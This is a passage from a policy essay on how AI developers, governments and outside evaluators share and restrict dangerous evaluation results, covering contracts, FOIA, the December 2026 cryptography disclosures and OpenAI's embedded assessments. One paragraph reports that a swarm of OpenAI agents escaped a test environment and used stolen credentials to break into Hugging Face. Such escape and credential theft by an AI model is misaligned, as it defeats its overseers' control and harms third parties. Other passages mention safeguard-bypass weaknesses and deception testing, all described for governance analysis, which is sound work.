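The third term gives Larkfield a direct claim against each new reader. The deadlines come from ORCON, the originator-control system for classified intelligence, and the ban on restricting results to avoid embarrassment comes from the rules for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). The referee matters because a private company has no Director of National Intelligence above it to hear appeals.

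These terms would give Larkfield more control over readers than an agency has over ordinary CUI. They are weakest in dealing with a breach once it has happened.

Suppose the firm charges $400,000 for the audit and the contract caps its liability at that fee, as commercial contracts often do. An employee sends the prompts on pages 22–25 to a friend, who posts them online. Criminals use them with another company's model to break into hospitals, which lose $50 million. Larkfield can recover at most $400,000, or 0.8 per cent of the hospitals' losses.

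Removing the cap would be of limited help. Contract damages would compensate Larkfield for its own losses but not the hospitals, which were not parties to the contract. The hospitals would need another legal claim, such as negligence, and would have to prove that the leak led to the attack. Larkfield could not rely on a $50 million penalty clause either, because US courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages far above a reasonable estimate of the claimant's own loss, and a small audit firm could not pay that much.

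A court order is more useful if Larkfield learns of a planned disclosure in time, but it cannot remove the prompts from every computer that has downloaded them. Harm to the firm's reputation may be a stronger deterrent than the damages, because developers would stop hiring an auditor that leaked. An employee who is about to leave the industry has less reason to worry about the firm losing that work.

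The law punishes disclosure of Restricted Data far more severely. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses it with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life, whether or not they held the data lawfully or had ever signed an agreement.

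## Sharing results with government testers

Larkfield could offer a government tester the agreement it drafted for Ingrid's audit firm, but the tester's agency might not be able to accept all of it. The rules for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) may limit what the agency can promise, the agency has to answer public requests for its records, and its officials may learn of a danger that another agency needs to deal with. A developer can still ask for named readers, a list of other agencies that may receive the report, and notice before anyone shares it beyond that list.

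### The channels that exist

In the United States, the usual testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Developers work with it voluntarily. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute said it would work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies, so officials expected some sharing between the two countries from the start. It did not say in the announcement which other US agencies could read the results, or whether a company could object.

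That British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and also relies on developers' cooperation. In 2024 it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential and publish only some results, leaving out proprietary material and anything sensitive for national security. A developer can tell from this roughly what the public will see, but not what other British departments will see.

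President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a classified process to benchmark models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early government access to models, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), advised by other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds that the government helps to choose those partners, and that the order disclaims any mandatory licence.

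Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that early access comes with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risk. The public cannot read the details of these protections. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore don't know which agencies may read a developer's results under it, or whether the developer can refuse any agency access.

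It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. A company hoping to release a model soon is unlikely to sue or to insist on a veto over who reads its test results.

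### Naming readers and choosing what to send

Nadia's table lets "government testers" read all 28 restricted pages of the Wren 4 report. Naming a group was enough for planning, but she now has to send files to particular people. Suppose she sends them to Ana, the government tester from the earlier example, who works at CAISI.

Nadia should name Ana, a deputy, and the agency lawyer who would handle any public request for the report. An urgent message may sit unread while Ana is on holiday if she is the only person named, but Nadia will not know who has read the report if she names CAISI as a whole.

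She should also send the restricted parts as separate files. Ana needs the unpublished tasks, prompts and transcripts to check Larkfield's claim about well-defended networks. Pages 35–38, which describe the two safeguard weaknesses, can go to a colleague of Ana's who tests safeguards. Larkfield could let that colleague read the most sensitive pages on its own computers. An agency generally does not have to release a document it never obtained, although the colleague's notes would be government records.

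Keeping the weaknesses in a separate file has limited value if Ana also has access to Wren 4, because she may find the same weaknesses herself and the government may share its own findings without Larkfield's consent. The agreement should therefore cover what the testers discover as well as what Larkfield sends. A reasonable term would require CAISI to tell Larkfield about a new weakness before telling anyone outside the government, except in an emergency.

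### Which agencies may receive it next

Ana can test a model but cannot protect a hospital from hackers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to get findings about dangerous abilities to people who can act on them. It adapted a practice from cybersecurity, where researchers commonly report a flaw privately so that someone can repair it before the public hears of it. A developer or other "finder" would report a dangerous ability to a coordinator inside the government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defender" agencies, organised into working groups, each with a lead agency. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability became public knowledge.

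Under the proposal, Congress would appoint the coordinator and strengthen the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress had not appointed the coordinator by early December 2026.

The June 2026 order revived part of the idea by calling for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July, which would coordinate AI-assisted searches for software flaws, check the findings and manage the distribution of patches, according to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. This suits a bug that Wren 4 finds in hospital software better than it suits Larkfield's main finding, because software patches don't address a model's skill at breaking into poorly protected systems. The NSA's classified benchmarks cover that kind of ability, but neither arrangement is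 designed for a worrying result in biology.

Without a coordinator, Larkfield has to choose the defender agencies itself. It could agree on a list of them with CAISI in advance, much as originators of ORCON intelligence can approve likely readers before anyone asks.

| Next reader | What Ana may pass on without asking | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | The whole report | Compare Wren 4 with other models and protect sensitive government networks |
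| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The threat model and a plain description of each weakness | Warn hospitals and utilities |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unpublished tasks, prompts and transcripts | Repeat the tests |
| Anyone else | The public pages | Ask Larkfield for more |

If CAISI plans to designate its copy as CUI, Larkfield should ask CAISI beforehand to mark each file DL ONLY, with a different list of names for each.

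### When consent should give way to a warning

Suppose Ana learns that one of the weaknesses would let criminals use Wren 4 to attack a common hospital system. She wants to tell the health department, which is not on the list, but Larkfield would rather wait until it launches Wren 4 in eight weeks. If there is a 5 per cent chance each week that a criminal independently finds the weakness, the chance is about 34 per cent over eight weeks, compared with about 2 per cent over a three-day wait for an answer.

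These invented numbers support setting a short deadline for consent more than abolishing the consent requirement. Ana should be free to warn the health department if delay could plausibly lead to severe harm, the department can help prevent it, and Larkfield has refused consent or missed the deadline. If people may be in danger within hours, she should send the warning first and tell Larkfield afterwards. Either warning should contain only what the department needs. For example, the department can tell hospitals to switch off remote access without having the prompt that made Wren 4 attack them.

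A developer might object that officials could call anything an emergency. Sharing is voluntary, so a company that no longer trusts the testers can stop sending them its most worrying results. One safeguard is to require Ana to record her reasons and send them to Larkfield within 24 hours. This would not retract the warning, but Larkfield could complain to her superiors, and a pattern of weak reasons would be easy to see.

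### Freedom-of-information requests

A journalist can request CAISI's copy of the Wren 4 report under the US Freedom of Information Act. Larkfield's best protection is the Act's fourth exemption, which covers trade secrets. It also covers privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person, a term that includes companies.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had requested figures on how much each shop took in food stamps. The Supreme Court ruled that the figures were exempt from disclosure. It held that information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary, so Larkfield should get one in writing. It should also avoid sending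 the prompts to anyone who hasn't agreed to keep them private, because this would weaken its claim that it keeps them private.

The exemption protects what CAISI obtained from Larkfield, but not everything CAISI finds out itself. If Ana runs her own test, the agency could withhold the parts of her results that reveal Larkfield's secrets, but might have to release the rest. A cooperative research and development agreement, which a federal laboratory can sign with a company, would help because it allows the laboratory to protect results for up to five years if they would have been confidential commercial information had the company supplied them.

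The Act has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a man living near a naval base in Washington State asked for maps showing how far an explosion in the base's weapons stores would reach. The Navy refused, citing the exemption for internal personnel rules, but the Supreme Court held that this exemption did not cover the maps. The Court pointed to others that might, including the one for classified information. Larkfield may therefore have to argue that a transcript is commercially valuable when its real worry is that the transcript would help criminals. Classifying the transcript would solve that problem, but Larkfield's own staff might then be unable to read the government's version, as happened with the nuclear tests of Claude.

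An agency must generally notify a company before releasing information the company has marked as commercially confidential. The company can object, and can sue if the agency overrules it. Nadia should add a commercial marking to each page that qualifies for one, since the marking "dangerous" alone would not trigger this notice.

British law comes closer to addressing the danger of releasing results. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information whose release would be likely to endanger someone's health or safety, though officials must still weigh this against the public interest in releasing it. Other exemptions cover commercial interests, national security and information supplied in confidence.

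### Compulsory reporting in the EU and California

Some reporting is compulsory in the European Union and California, and the laws that require it also say how officials must treat the reports.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and give information to the European Commission. Article 78 obliges the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It also covers public and national security interests, so a developer need not present information about a hazard as a commercial secret. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality.

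Article 78 contains a narrow rule that resembles originator control. When national authorities exchange confidential information about certain high-risk systems that police, border or asylum authorities use, the recipient must consult the originating authority before making a disclosure that would endanger security. The recipient does not need the originator's consent, and the originator is a public authority, not the developer.

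California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

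These reports are exempt from California's public records law. This protects developers from journalists' requests more firmly than the federal exemption does. But the state may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government without the developer's consent, provided it strongly considers the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. If a federal agency receives a copy, the state exemption does not govern how that agency answers a request for it.

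### Sharing between national institutes

After a developer gives results to one government, another government may want them too. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to give the wider international network of institutes. Officials would ask whether the information might be proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, they would share it by default. If an answer is unclear, they would decide case by case. If the information is clearly sensitive, they would keep it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally.

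Evaluation standards and testing software are in the group to share by default. Detailed evaluation methods need a case-by-case decision because they may include ways to bring out dangerous abilities. The results of a model's pre-release tests also need a case-by-case decision if the institutes share them after the release. Before the release, Thurnherr would keep them from the network, since a leak could help commercial rivals or competing states.

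The release date is a sensible dividing line for commercial secrets but a poor one for safeguard weaknesses. Few people can use a prompt that switches off Wren 4's safeguards before the model is released, but afterwards anyone with an account can try it until Larkfield fixes the weakness. For pages 35–38, the institutes should therefore use the date of the fix instead.

Thurnherr does not require the developer's consent for sharing, but she counts a company's loss of trust as a drawback, because an institute that cannot compel disclosure may receive less information next time. Asking Larkfield beforehand would remove much of the uncertainty about losing its trust. It would also give Larkfield a chance to block the sharing of an embarrassing result, so the ban on refusing consent to avoid embarrassment should apply here too.

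The framework's categories are broad, as Thurnherr acknowledges. "Evaluation results" could mean Wren 4's total score, which is already public, or nine transcripts that an attacker might study. Nadia's page-by-page markings would give officials more precise guidance.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

The best-known case of developers taking dangerous results to a government became public in December 2026. It concerned cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. Developers test whether their models can find faster ways to solve these problems.

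Some of these results were safe to publish. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital-signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

#### What the companies told the government and withheld from everyone else

Other results did affect systems in use. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

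In VandeHei's broader account, at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

The companies named no algorithms in their statement, and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. But they said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. This was enough for other organisations to know they should switch to the new standards. Both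 companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

#### How the news spread

The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office spoke first, announcing on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch. According to VandeHei, this warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

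Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He said questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA".

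Thurnherr had allowed for this kind of sharing with a trusted ally, though here it went through security agencies. It is unclear whether the UK AI Security Institute received anything.

The NSA may also have tried to limit the research itself. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it was unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. On 8 December the NSA pushed back against these reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies did not mention a pause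 in their joint statement, but they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

If the reports are right, the request went well beyond originator control, because a recipient of the results was asking the originators to stop producing more.

#### What outsiders worked out

Public accounts from that week included clues about the affected algorithms, but not the companies' methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected several of these clues. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said it had received a briefing and advised people to assume RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Both protect much of the web. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a common elliptic curve, was "broken", a word cryptographers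 use more loosely than other people do.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) explains that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken them. The NSA also suggested that larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from the methods the NSA singled out that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.

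Any of these people may be wrong, but if they are right, the identity of the algorithm became known within about two days, partly through advice meant to protect people. The advice below Ruth's tear line had the same weakness. The NSA could have given vaguer advice, but operators would have had less idea what to replace first.

Secrecy also made the danger hard to judge. On 30 November Anthropic had published a different, theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. It had first shown that work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers, and independent experts could say publicly that it was not a practical threat. Nobody outside could do the same for the secret findings. Soghoian understood that the people who knew about them had promised secrecy, and feared that rushed upgrades would break important systems. *The world is not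 ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, while the price of Bitcoin plunged.

The companies and the government could have reduced this confusion by letting one or two respected cryptographers read the findings and publish a short opinion on their severity. A few more people would have read the findings, but far fewer than spent that week guessing.

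#### Whether originator control worked

The secret apparently held for months, even though at least three companies and two governments eventually knew something about it. Whitehouse also refused to add details and referred questions back to the sender, as a recipient under originator control should. But he referred them to the NSA, not to the companies that made the discovery.

It is therefore hard to credit originator control in particular. The companies may have had a veto that the government respected, or the NSA may have taken over the decisions once it had the findings. Both would have looked much the same from outside, and both are consistent with the companies' statement that they were consulted on what to disclose and when. The government issued its warning early, which suggests that the companies did not fully control the schedule.

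Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies agreed to the British briefing, who briefed Cloudflare, or whether the government classified the findings. They also do not know what would have happened if a company had wanted to publish over the government's objection.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. But an agency that breaks codes may have a reason to delay warning about a weak one. A developer with such a finding should therefore also report it to an agency whose main job is defence, and agree in advance that either agency may issue the warning.

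## Sharing results with auditors and outside evaluators

A developer may want to delay bad news about its own model, and it has more power over an outside evaluator than over a government. Larkfield cannot stop a federal agency from sharing the agency's own findings, but it can hire Ingrid's audit firm under a contract that bars her from publishing hers.

### What an evaluator needs to see

Ingrid could not support Larkfield's claim about well-defended networks because Larkfield's lawyer had withheld the transcripts of Wren 4's nine failures. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers terms for describing disputes like this one. It defines three access levels that combine access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

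| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the evaluator learns about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, including versions without safety training, and read its reasoning | Brief assertions about the results | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Train it further on the evaluator's own data, and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 working days |
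| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal calculations | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give evaluators "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues think means at least AL1. Evaluators have sometimes had less than that. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that tests whether models deceive people, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

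AL1 would leave Ingrid with little more than Larkfield's assurances. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an assurance of this kind, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. At AL2, Larkfield would describe its methods in detail, and Ingrid could run more thorough tests of her own. But she would get the transcripts only at AL3, which Charnock and colleagues consider experimental.

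Charnock and colleagues allow a developer to choose a different level for each kind of access, so Larkfield could give Ingrid AL3 information about its tests and only AL1 access to the model. AL3 is risky mostly because an evaluator who can inspect a model's internals might reconstruct parts of it, and reading nine transcripts of failed attacks carries no such risk. This split would suit an auditor checking an existing claim, but an evaluator looking for unknown dangers would probably rather have deeper access to the model and more time.

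Some transcripts contain hazardous details, such as the name of a pathogen. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers redact sensitive information that is not central to the results, send high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security, or use non-disclosure agreements.

Better security lets a developer share more without limiting what the evaluator may say afterwards. Larkfield could give Ingrid an account that expires after the audit, and log which files she opens. A non-disclosure agreement, however, can stop her from publishing her opinion as well as from leaking a prompt. Charnock and colleagues discuss such agreements only as protection against leaks.

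### How a developer can block bad news

Suppose Larkfield relents and gives Ingrid the transcripts. She discovers that the practice network wrongly blocked ordinary software in six of the nine failures. Larkfield fixes the fault and reruns those six tasks, and Wren 4 solves four of them. Wren 4 has now solved five of the ten hardest tasks, and Larkfield had said it would raise the model's risk rating if it solved four.

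Ingrid wants to publish this before Wren 4 goes on sale in two weeks. But before her firm signed the agreement, Larkfield's lawyer deleted from the draft the provision for a referee and the ban on refusing consent to avoid embarrassment. Larkfield now refuses consent, saying her report would reveal the design of a confidential test.

The general argument about this conflict of interest has four premises:

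1. The developer is the originator of the results, or has an originator's powers over them by contract.
2. The results are evidence about whether the developer's own product is safe, so the developer is also the party on trial.
3. Under originator control, an evaluator may not pass the results on without the developer's consent.
4. The developer can refuse consent without showing that release would be dangerous.

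If all four are true, the developer can block bad news as easily as hazardous detail.

The most doubtful premise is that a developer has an originator's powers over tests that somebody else ran. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) support this premise for unreleased models. OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of those models and any work an evaluator produces with them. The evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and do not require it to give reasons. The confidentiality terms expire after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the excerpts.

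In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit group, OpenAI said that evaluators could publish without approval if the model had already been released and they tested it independently. Ingrid could therefore wait until Wren 4 goes on sale and repeat the tests. But the public would already be using it, and its safeguards might block the hacking tasks, which would hide what the model can do without them.

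The argument proves only that developers can block unfavourable reports. It is harder to tell whether they do, because nobody outside sees the blocked reports. Suppose evaluators write 20 reports, five of them unfavourable, and developers block three of those five. Only two of the 17 published reports, or 12 per cent, would be unfavourable, compared with 25 per cent of all 20, so readers would be too optimistic even if every published report were accurate.

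An evaluator that has published one damaging report may also reasonably worry that the developer won't invite it back, even if nobody at the company has threatened anything. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results, but the company still chooses whom to invite next time.

### Testing the developers' reply

OpenAI reviews evaluators' drafts to protect confidential information and check the facts. It notes that METR and Apollo Research, among others, have published reports after this review. Developers can defend a right of approval on several grounds, some much better than others.

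Security is a good reason to withhold details. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safeguards may learn how to bypass them, and that a leak would help attackers. That risk justifies Larkfield in keeping pages 35–38 out of Ingrid's report, but not in withholding her conclusion that the original tests were faulty.

Ingrid can protect trade secrets in much the same way. An evaluator might deduce a model's size from the probabilities the model assigns to words, and a rival would like to know the size. But Ingrid does not need to mention Wren 4's size or the exact layout of the practice network to report that the network blocked software it should have allowed.

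Letting the developer check facts is useful too, since an evaluator can misread a test as easily as a developer can. Larkfield can correct Ingrid's mistakes without the power to stop her publishing, as long as it has the right to see her draft and publish a reply.

The developers' best argument, like the CIA directorate's about its informants, is that sources may be less willing to share information if they expect it to spread. Companies often have no legal duty to invite outside evaluators, so if Larkfield expects Ingrid to publish whatever she likes, it may show her less next time or hire nobody. Through Ingrid's contract, Larkfield did at least learn that Wren 4 was more capable than it had thought, and it can now improve its safeguards even if the public never hears why.

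But this supports some limits on publication without showing that developers need an unlimited veto. Larkfield has its own reason to keep an auditor, because customers may not believe its claims without one. Signing the European code also makes it harder for a developer to withdraw access altogether. The survey suggests that at least one other developer was willing to promise more than OpenAI. That developer listed several arrangements, including a commitment to reproduce an evaluator's report in its own model documentation without redactions. This is weak evidence, because the company declined to name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them whether it kept the promise.

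When OpenAI finds a flaw in another organisation's software, it may in some circumstances tell the authorities or the public without that organisation's consent, and it does not commit to strict timelines. Ingrid does not have the same freedom. A company can often patch a software flaw, while a model's skill at hacking is harder to remove. That is a reason to be careful with the details of Ingrid's findings, but it does not explain why a model's developer should have the final say over disclosure when the maker of flawed software does not.

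### ORCON creep

A developer's control can spread well beyond one report. In his 2004 article *ORCON Creep*, the public administration scholar Alasdair Roberts described how this happens among governments. Governments were sharing more security information with one another, on condition that recipients did not release it without the originator's consent. Roberts argued that as this sharing grew, other governments could block the release of more of the information each government held, which made it harder for citizens to hold their own officials to account. For example, a city council might ask its police chief why officers had watched a particular mosque and be told that only a federal agency could release the answer.

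The Federation of American Scientists made a related complaint about a Markle Foundation task force that wanted security information to be available to "authorized users". These included officials but not ordinary citizens, so under the plan information could flow much more freely without any of it reaching the public.

Something similar could happen to Pell, the testing firm. Suppose Pell also reads Wren 4's transcripts and learns to look for faults in practice networks. Its next client is Orrery, whose tests may have the same fault. OpenAI's published terms forbid evaluators from using confidential information for anything except their work for OpenAI. If Pell signed the same terms with Larkfield, it could not apply what it learned there to Orrery's tests. Charnock and colleagues count the movement of know-how between companies as a security risk, which it is for the companies, but it is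 also a large part of what makes an evaluator who has seen many models valuable to everyone else.

After five years of such contracts, Pell might understand the industry's weaknesses better than anyone but be free to discuss almost none of them. If a legislator asked whether developers' hacking tests were reliable, Pell would have to answer vaguely or delay answering until it had asked every client for permission.

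Roberts's argument only partly applies to Pell. Citizens elect their governments and often have a legal right to see government records, but they don't elect Pell and have no general right to read its files. A secretive evaluator may also be better than none. The argument becomes much stronger if a regulator accepts Pell's private opinion instead of checking the model itself, because the public would then depend on evidence it could see only with the developer's permission.

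### Whether contracts forbid hiding embarrassment

The rules for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) ban hiding information because it is embarrassing. The nearest equivalent for AI evaluators appeared on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its safety work from inside the company.

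*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

This ban is an improvement on the 2025 excerpts, which include none, but the word "simply" leaves a large gap. Most of what Apollo sees inside OpenAI will be confidential, so OpenAI could usually find a second reason to redact an unfavourable finding. The CUI ban has the same weakness, but holders of CUI can appeal to the Information Security Oversight Office, whereas Apollo has no government office to appeal to.

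Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce accepts no payment and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce doesn't mention any ban on redacting findings because they are embarrassing. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report which access requests OpenAI refused, information that a redacted report would not give readers.

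Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's executives but part of the organisation Transluce is assessing. If the committee agreed with the executives, the public would hear nothing about the internal models.

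### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can also learn from a developer's staff, who know which tests went badly and which questions nobody has asked. In autumn 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how safely employees could help evaluators.

That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

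ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect this to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

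The three replied in a joint letter on 8 October. They denied any foul play in their communication with METR, and denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. Each also gave a separate explanation:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.
- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its technical staff had not completed her request to remove it.
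- Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI has not said publicly which information the three mishandled or who received it. Outsiders do not know whether Korbak gave METR anything that OpenAI had not authorised, or whether METR played any part in the decision. The dismissals may have more than one cause, since the reason Wang reports has nothing to do with METR.

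OpenAI's account and Korbak's are also partly compatible. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and OpenAI may still have had a legitimate objection to how he did it. A company needs to be able to discipline someone who sends an evaluator the wrong files. But a company that wanted to punish someone for being too frank could give the same reason, and outsiders could not tell the difference without seeing the evidence.

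The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which is one of the four organisations it chose in November. Whether it reduced auditors' access is more disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

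If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. There is no public evidence that the dismissals led to these limits, but an employee who remembers the dismissals might well hesitate to ask to be on the list.

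### Contract terms that might help, and how they fail

Ingrid's firm could ask for better terms before its next audit. The simplest would limit Larkfield to a veto over hazards:

> Larkfield may require the Auditor to remove a passage only if publishing it would materially help someone to cause severe harm. Larkfield must identify the passage and explain the harm in writing.

This stops Larkfield from objecting to a complaint about careless record-keeping. It works much less well for the finding that Wren 4 solved five of the ten hardest tasks, because that finding is embarrassing and criminals can learn from it that the model is worth trying. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, unlike a financial audit, the worst news for the developer is often the most hazardous to release, so the developer can make a plausible safety argument against publishing what the public most needs to know. Many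 developers would also refuse to sign unless the veto covered trade secrets, which would give them a second excuse for withholding results.

A deadline deals with delay:

> Larkfield must send any objection within ten working days of receiving a draft. If it sends none, the Auditor may publish.

Larkfield can wait until the tenth day and then object to everything. Wren 4 goes on sale in two weeks, so Ingrid's warning would then come too late. The term also lets Ingrid publish a dangerous prompt if the only person who would have recognised it is on holiday. A shorter limit of perhaps five days, with two named reviewers, would reduce both problems.

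Developers also want time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include this, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is sensible for the two safeguard weaknesses, and a contract could allow extra weeks for them. Larkfield can correct a false claim in its public summary in an afternoon, so that correction does not need extra weeks.

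If Larkfield and Ingrid still disagree, somebody else has to decide:

> The Referee will read each disputed passage and decide within five working days whether the Auditor may publish it. Both parties will accept the decision.

A referee can examine Larkfield's reasons for objecting to a passage without publishing the hazard, which a deadline or a ban on hiding embarrassing findings can't achieve. But Larkfield could dispute 60 passages. Reviewing them at two hours each would take the referee 120 hours, or three working weeks, and Wren 4 would go on sale before the review ended. The contract should therefore let Ingrid publish every undisputed passage at once and make Larkfield pay for each objection it loses.

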